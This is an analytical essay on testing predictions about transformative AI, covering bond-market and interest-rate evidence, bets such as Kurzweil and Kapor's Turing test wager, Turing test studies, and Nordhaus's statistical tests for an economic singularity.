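Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". They argue that the disagreement between the two camps depends less on technical facts than on different views of how technology changes society. The camps differ on whether a non-biological machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress will stay exponential.

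Their best example is the dispute between Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis, who supplied much of the data for *The Singularity Is Near* but drew the opposite conclusion from it. Modis fits the data with S-curves, which eventually level off. Kurzweil replied that they disagreed only about how long the levelling off would take. The data they shared could not settle the matter, because an S-curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential.

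Both habits of thought have produced errors. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams started from the doubling of coal output, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it is now around 92%.

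Fisher and Severini also warn that survey figures can conceal these beliefs. About 68% of respondents to the surveys Bostrom used came from conferences the pollsters had organised. The later AI Impacts surveys are less open to this criticism because the organisers invited everyone who had published in leading venues.

Fisher and Severini's argument explains why clever people can look at the same chart and disagree, but they go too far in suggesting that these questions may never be fully answerable. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's doubt that an AI trained on what people do will do better than people. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against that view. METR's work at Anthropic likewise made part of the argument about accelerating progress measurable. Fisher and Severini also say that anyone who expects AGI soon must show that technology will keep growing exponentially,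 but slower progress could be enough if AGI is already close.

### What interest rates should show

People who believe that superhuman AI is about to transform the world should behave differently now. At the start of 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for signs of this in real interest rates, the rates lenders earn above inflation. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today, and so does someone who expects to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. Real interest rates should therefore rise in both cases, whereas share prices should fall if people expect extinction.

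A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, expresses this as

r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future (including the chance of death), g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ is how strongly people prefer steady consumption to feast and famine. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Because future growth is uncertain, Chow and colleagues also built a model with probabilities. They assumed that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as farming or industry did, has an 85% chance of raising growth to 30% a year and a 15% chance of killing everyone. The table shows how much various forecasts should add to the interest rate on a 30-year loan.

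| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (based on Cotra's forecasts) | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, below even the 2.8% that the model gave with no AI. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within ten years or investors were making an enormous mistake. In support, they found that high real rates had tended to come before fast growth in four rich countries, although the periods overlapped and the sample was small. They had no direct evidence about extinction but cited research from Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy.

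### What has happened to rates since

By August 2026 the American 30-year real rate had risen to about 3%, near its highest in 18 years, according to *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). If expectations of transformative AI had caused the whole 1.4-point rise, the table would imply roughly a one-in-four chance by 2043. But large technology companies had also sold almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026, double the total for 2025, and governments were borrowing heavily. Borrowing to build data centres can raise rates even if households expect nothing unusual.

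Yasmin (2026) reports in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* that Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thinks investors may be expecting an AI productivity boom. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) instead blames government debt for the rise in yields. He found that expected borrowing costs for the distant future didn't fall when AI shares did in early November. His test is sensible, but it covers only one week.

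Studies of AI news cover more events and also count against the idea that AI optimism is raising interest rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. They fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner. The overall result is statistically significant when the window is 15 trading days either side of a release. When the window is 30 days, the result is not significant after a correction for testing many bonds at once.

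*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines estimates of the natural interest rate, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Those estimates have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in three-day windows around AI releases. News about government budgets explained only about a fifth of the rise, so most of it remains unexplained.

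Investors evidently react to AI news, but it is hard to say what they are thinking. In the simplest model, falling yields mean that investors expect slower consumption growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, which is an odd response to faster AI progress. Kung, Paron and the economist Hanno Lustig offer a more natural explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending, so good news about AI makes government debt safer, and investors accept a lower return on it.

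The effect on interest rates also depends on how the gains from AI are distributed. A 2026 model by the economist Caleb Maresca, which Marginal Revolution describes in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows people to fare differently when AI automates most work. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had found that people racing to build up wealth before AI arrives could push rates up. Since reasonable models give opposite directions for interest rates, nobody can infer a date for AGI from the bond market.

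Halperin still thinks interest rates rule out the most extreme expectations. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he says expected growth of 30% a year would certainly raise rates a lot, but an expectation of 5% would be hard to detect. This is a reasonable reading of what investors expect about the economy, but it is weaker evidence about machine intelligence, because a superintelligence could exist for years before it raised growth that far, especially if adoption is slow.

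### What bets can show

Anyone who thinks the market has set interest rates too low can bet on a rise by selling borrowed long-term bonds and buying them back later, at a lower price if rates do rise. Chow and colleagues mention that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had publicly described making such a bet. They estimated that a rise of three percentage points would cut the value of one fund of long-term bonds by about 60%. By the same rule, the rise since 2022 would have cut the fund's value by about 28%. Someone who made the bet because of their views on AI would have profited even if government debt caused the whole rise, so the profit wouldn't show that they were right about AI.

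The bet also fails if catastrophe comes overnight, since the market has no time to react. Someone who expects that outcome should prefer to receive money now and repay it later. Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017 with the economist Bryan Caplan, who paid him $100 at once. Yudkowsky will owe $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. If he could have borrowed elsewhere at 2% above inflation, the bet made financial sense only if he put the chance of doom by then above about 35%. If his borrowing rate was 5.5% above inflation, the bet was a fair loan even if he saw no danger. A $100 stake is also too small to be good evidence of anyone's beliefs.

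Expecting abundance distorts bets in another way, because extra money matters less to people who are already rich. Suppose someone is 80% sure that AI will make everyone ten times richer by 2035. Suppose also that each dollar would then be worth a tenth as much to them. They should bet on this happening only if they stand to win at least $2.50 for every dollar they risk. An observer who ignored the change in the value of money would infer from those odds that they were only 29% sure.

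The same problem can make share prices misleading. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper that AI agents largely wrote, models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against a singularity that would leave them worse off. In that case, high share prices could reflect fear as well as optimism. Bets on events that come before any singularity avoid most of these difficulties. For example, Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, when the winner should still have a use for the money.

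## How can a single prediction be tested?

Kurzweil and Kapor could bet on the Turing test only because they first agreed on who would judge it, how long it would last and the deadline for passing it. A reader can set such terms for any prediction without betting money. Kurzweil's 2029 claim is clear and quite likely to come true. Son never gave the definition needed to test his claim, and nobody can test the claim that superhuman AI will end poverty or disease until someone rewrites it.

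### A procedure in six steps

1. Restate the claim with a threshold, a date and a probability.
2. Split it into separate claims, including any unstated assumptions.
3. Decide what kind of prediction each part is.
4. Ask whether anyone can be an expert on the subject.
5. List what should happen earlier if the claim is true.
6. Write down, before the evidence comes in, what would change your mind.

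Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research applies most of these steps to Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Greenblatt turned Anthropic's description into three abilities that people could check: doing AI research without human help, doing the scientific research that people can do remotely, and doing the vast majority of remote office jobs. Anthropic had given no probability, and its wording ranged from "we expect" to "could", so he assumed about 50%.

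Restating a claim can reveal that it rules out very little. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a proof that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. Such a proof still allows a superhuman AI that outperforms people in every situation they will ever meet.

Unstated assumptions are harder to find, especially in forecasts that extend a historical pattern. Armstrong and colleagues suggest asking whether the pattern would have held if history had gone slightly differently. Hanson's series of ever faster economic eras does poorly on this test, because the Industrial Revolution might have come much later if Europe had lacked large coal reserves. Moore's law does better. It probably needed a free market, but it is hard to think of another small change that would have broken it.

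The third step matters because different kinds of prediction fail in different ways. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish four:

| Kind | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | A machine will pass the Turing test by 2000 | The date passes without the event |
| Scenario | If human-level AI is cheap to copy and run, it will cause mass unemployment | Such AI exists and most people keep their jobs |
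| Plan | People can build AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it | Someone carries out the plan and it fails |
| Statement about the field | Nobody can build AI without a new theory of knowledge | Someone builds it without one |

For the fourth step, Armstrong and colleagues use the psychologist James Shanteau's list of conditions that affect expert performance. Experts do well when a task repeats, gives feedback, allows objective analysis and breaks into smaller parts. They do badly when each case is unique, feedback is missing and they disagree about what they are looking at. Predicting the date of human-level AI has nearly all the features that make experts do badly. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem for which nobody could predict a solution date. Most AI researchers later misjudged when AI would solve a problem of that kind.

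Forecasters can make more accurate predictions by breaking the question into parts, since a chip designer may know a lot about next year's chips but have no special knowledge of superintelligence. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that readers check whether a famous name is swaying them by imagining that the same prediction came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If it then seems less convincing, the reader was relying on the name.

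Greenblatt's essay also shows how hard the fifth step can be. He worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 and concluded that AI should make Anthropic's research engineers about 1.8 times as productive by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and 5 times by September. An early sign is useful only if people on both sides would recognise it. But estimates from the second half of 2026 range from Kokotajlo's twofold gain for programmers to Cotra's tenfold gain in research labour, so observers can't agree whether the September sign appeared.

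For the last step, Greenblatt set his July 2027 deadline in advance and asked the forecast's supporters to admit the mistake and change their views if they turned out to be wrong.

### Brooks's seven errors

The procedure tests the claim itself, but knowing how forecasters go wrong also helps. Brooks (2017) listed seven errors that he thought led to exaggerated predictions about AI. The table compares them with events since then.

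| Error | What recent events suggest |
|---|---|
| Overestimating a technology's effect in the short run and underestimating it in the long run | Mixed. The economy has changed little so far, but forecasters underestimated AI's short-run progress on tests |
| Imagining magic: giving a future machine powers without limits | Still a good warning, since no evidence could refute a claim about unlimited powers |
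| Taking good performance at one task for general competence | Weaker than in 2017, but still common |
| Relying on "suitcase words" such as "learn" and "understand", which hold many meanings | Weaker, because AI now does more of what these words mean |
| Assuming that exponential trends will continue | Mixed. Some AI trends have lasted longer than Brooks's argument suggested |
| Imagining Hollywood scenarios, in which one invention arrives in an otherwise unchanged world | Supported so far. People are dealing with troublesome AI agents well before any superintelligence |
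| Underestimating how long deployment takes | Supported for physical machines, weaker for software |

Brooks's warnings have held up better than his examples. He wrote in 2017 that a program could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" but couldn't answer whether a person can eat a Frisbee. He also wrote that no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Today's chatbots can answer the Frisbee question and understand code that well. He described machine learning as needing a purpose-built system for each new subject, but a single general model can now write software and design proteins. Test results still mislead people about AI's competence, though, as METR found when it had software maintainers review AI-written code.

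Brooks's best example of a failed trend is the iPod. The storage in a $400 model doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. If the trend had continued, it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Customers had stopped asking for more once they could carry all their music. Trends can also hit a physical limit, or may never have been exponential. Brooks put AI in the last group, calling the success of deep learning "an isolated event". That looks doubtful now that METR's time horizons have kept doubling for years, though they could still stall for any of his three reasons.

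Brooks's example of slow deployment was a driverless van that covered 20 kilometres of public motorway near Munich in 1987. Almost forty years later, driverless taxis serve only some cities. Software spreads faster because it needs no new vehicles or factories. For example, hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT within three years of its launch.

Sceptics' claims need to be tested in the same way. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), discussing Brooks's views, quotes the statement that "we are not on the verge of replacing scientists with AI programs". "On the verge" sets no date, so no event could clearly refute the statement.

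### Kurzweil's claim: a machine passes the Turing test by 2029

Kurzweil's claim has an unusually precise threshold. In 2002 he and Kapor made a bet, now with $20,000 at stake, and Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published the rules. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral, picks three judges and three people to compete with the computer. Each judge exchanges text messages with each of the four candidates for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

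- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank the candidates by how human they seem, its median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

If a computer does this before the end of 2029, Kurzweil wins. The committee still has some details to settle, such as how many of the session's trials, of which there are at least three, the computer has to pass. That could matter a lot. A computer that fools each judge 73% of the time, independently, would meet the first condition in 82% of single trials, but would meet it in three trials in a row only 55% of the time.

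The best-known evidence comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Each questioner chatted with a person and an AI at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then had to choose which one was human. The participants, 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, played 1,023 games. Some models received detailed instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Others received only some background facts and an instruction to pass as human in a Turing test.

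*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the published version, added a 15-minute experiment with 205 new participants. The table shows how often questioners mistook the machine for the human. At 50%, questioners are doing no better than guessing.

| System | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
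| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |

Questioners chose GPT-4.5 as the human far more often than they chose the real person. They usually recognised ELIZA, a weak program, which shows that they were not simply guessing. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model also passed a small test in Finland, which 36 people completed.

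These results don't settle the bet, because its interviews would last two hours, eight times as long as the conversations in the longer experiment. The computer would have to keep an invented life story consistent throughout, and Kurzweil conceded in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* that a fictional history is harder to defend than a real one. The committee could also choose judges who know how to expose a machine. Jones and Bergen's questioners mostly made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The questioners who did best typed something strange or tried to override the model's instructions.

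Turing's criterion was whether the questioner would be wrong as often with a machine as when telling a man from a woman. Some people defend the short test by saying that he set five minutes as the standard, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five minutes and the accompanying 70% figure come from his forecast for about the year 2000.

Kurzweil did not count the chatbot Eugene Goostman as a success for his prediction when its supporters announced in 2014 that it had passed a Turing test. He posted a transcript showing its weaknesses and predicted a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reports that in September 2026 he still stood by 2029 and predicted that human intelligence would increase up to a millionfold by 2045. In 2017 he had predicted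 a billionfold increase.

Kurzweil is likely to win his bet with Kapor. In autumn 2025, participants on the forecasting site Metaculus gave him an 85% chance in response to a question set by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* Two-hour tests with expert judges could provide earlier evidence, since the rules let either man arrange and pay for a session before 2029. If several leading models lost such tests badly in 2028, Kurzweil's chance should fall well below 85%.

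Kurzweil's further claim, that a machine that passes will "therefore" have human-level intelligence, needs its own test. In the five-minute games, GPT-4o without a persona did about as well as ELIZA, although GPT-4o could write essays and computer code and ELIZA could not. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how human a machine seems rather than how intelligent it is. A fair test would check a machine against a list of abilities, agreed before 2029, that includes work lasting weeks as well as conversation.

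### Son's claim: superintelligence by 2047

Son said that superintelligence was "definitely" coming within 30 years, so the deadline is 27 February 2047 and the probability is close to 100%. His prediction lacks a usable threshold for superintelligence, since neither his IQ figure nor Bostrom's definition provides one. One workable test would list 100 fields of intellectual work now. The prediction would come true if, in at least 95 of those fields, expert judges who didn't know who had produced each piece of work preferred the AI's to the best human's nine times out of ten.

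The claim has three parts: AI will match people across most intellectual work, it will go far beyond them, and nobody will stop it before it does. The third part is about politics, so it helps to estimate one probability for 2047 if research continues freely and another that allows for possible limits on AI.

Son's experience as an investor is little help in predicting a single event thirty years away, so his confidence adds almost nothing to an estimate of how likely it is. Evidence from the AI industry can improve that estimate. A good early sign would be a public demonstration, by the end of 2035, of AI carrying out AI research without human help.

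Suppose a reader gives Son's restated claim a 70% chance of being true, and thinks the early sign has an 85% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The reader should then raise the 70% to 87% if the sign appears, and lower it to 33% if it doesn't. Writing those two updated numbers down today will make it much harder to explain away a disappointing result in 2035.

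### The claim that superhuman AI will end disease or poverty

This claim is a scenario because it concerns what would happen if superhuman AI existed. Any deadline must therefore start when superhuman AI arrives, so the claim needs the same kind of threshold as Son's claim.

"Ending disease" is too broad to measure, partly because people cured of one disease live long enough to get another. A testable version is that cancer death rates in rich countries, adjusted for age, will halve within ten years of superhuman AI arriving. At the recent decline of about 2% a year, they would fall by about 18% in that time, so a halving would clearly show that something had changed. To show that AI was the cause, researchers would also need to record which treatments saved the additional lives and how scientists found those treatments.

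About one person in ten lives in extreme poverty, which the World Bank defines as living on less than $3 a day at 2021 prices. A testable claim would be that this share falls below 1% within 15 years of superhuman AI, and at least twice as fast as economists had projected without it. The comparison with projections is needed because poverty was already falling. If the share fell no faster than projected, the claim about poverty would be false, though the claim about disease could still be true if new cures kept appearing.

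Some links in the argument can be tested much sooner. If AI is good at choosing which drugs to test, more than the usual one in ten should succeed in human trials. Even a sample of ten drugs could be informative, because if AI were no better than today's methods, four or more would succeed only about 1% of the time. That many successes would be evidence that AI had improved drug discovery, but not that the drugs would reach everyone who needs them.

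### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If a singularity were approaching, it should also show up in economic statistics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* notes that Kurzweil has been reluctant to forecast economic growth from his ideas. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what the statistics should look like. He defines a singularity as the point after which ever faster improvements in information technology make economic growth rise sharply.

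The prediction depends on how easily information can replace other things, which economists again measure with the elasticity of substitution (here written σ). Computing had become about 53% cheaper every year since 1940, according to Nordhaus's 2017 draft, but software can't replace food, and factories need labour, energy and materials as well as data.

With a constant σ, the ratio of capital's income to workers' income grows at

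(1 − 1/σ) × the growth rate of effective capital per worker,

where "effective" means that a machine twice as good counts as two machines. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which Nordhaus set σ at 1.25 and let capital improve by 10% a year. The ratio then grows by 2% a year from those improvements alone. If capital starts with a third of all income, it has half after about 35 years and two-thirds after 70. Investment in extra machines would speed this up, and growth accelerates even though the pace of invention stays the same. With σ at 0.8 the ratio shrinks by 2.5% a year, and better computers gradually stop mattering.

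Nordhaus compared such predictions with American data. These are the main results:

| Quantity | If a singularity is near | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Share of spending on goods that are getting cheaper fastest | Rising | Mostly falling |
| Productivity growth | Speeding up | Slowing down |
| Price of investment goods compared with wages | Falling faster and faster | No acceleration |
| Capital compared with output | Rising rapidly | Not rising rapidly |
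| Capital's share of national income | Rising towards 100% | Rising slowly |
| Information technology's share of capital | Rising | Rising |

The spending result is based on 89 categories of consumer goods and services between 1929 and 2012. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* explains several of the other results in plain language. Futurism counted two of seven tests as pointing towards a singularity. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of the paper, reports that Nordhaus did not expect a singularity before 2100.

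Newer figures have moved slightly toward a singularity. Output per hour in American business has grown by roughly 2% a year since 2019, compared with about 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. But it grew by nearly 3% a year around the turn of the century, and no singularity followed. Furman also finds little clear sign of AI in the recent improvement. Workers' share of business income fell to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. That fits the test for capital's share, though weaker unions and more powerful companies could also explain it.

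The tests are good evidence against Altman's statement in July 2026 that the singularity has already begun, at least in Nordhaus's economic sense. They are much weaker evidence about the next ten years. AI could double the pace of research inside a few companies without visibly changing national productivity. The tests also rely on past patterns of substitution continuing, and AI that could do most jobs would change those patterns. One commenter on the same forum post accepted the results as evidence against an early singularity and said economic arguments alone would probably put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%, but still saw a meaningful chance of one soon.

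Someone who expects a singularity in the 2030s could commit to a figure now, such as productivity growth above 5% a year for three years running. American business productivity has not grown that fast for that long since records began in 1947, so such growth would be hard to dismiss as an ordinary boom.
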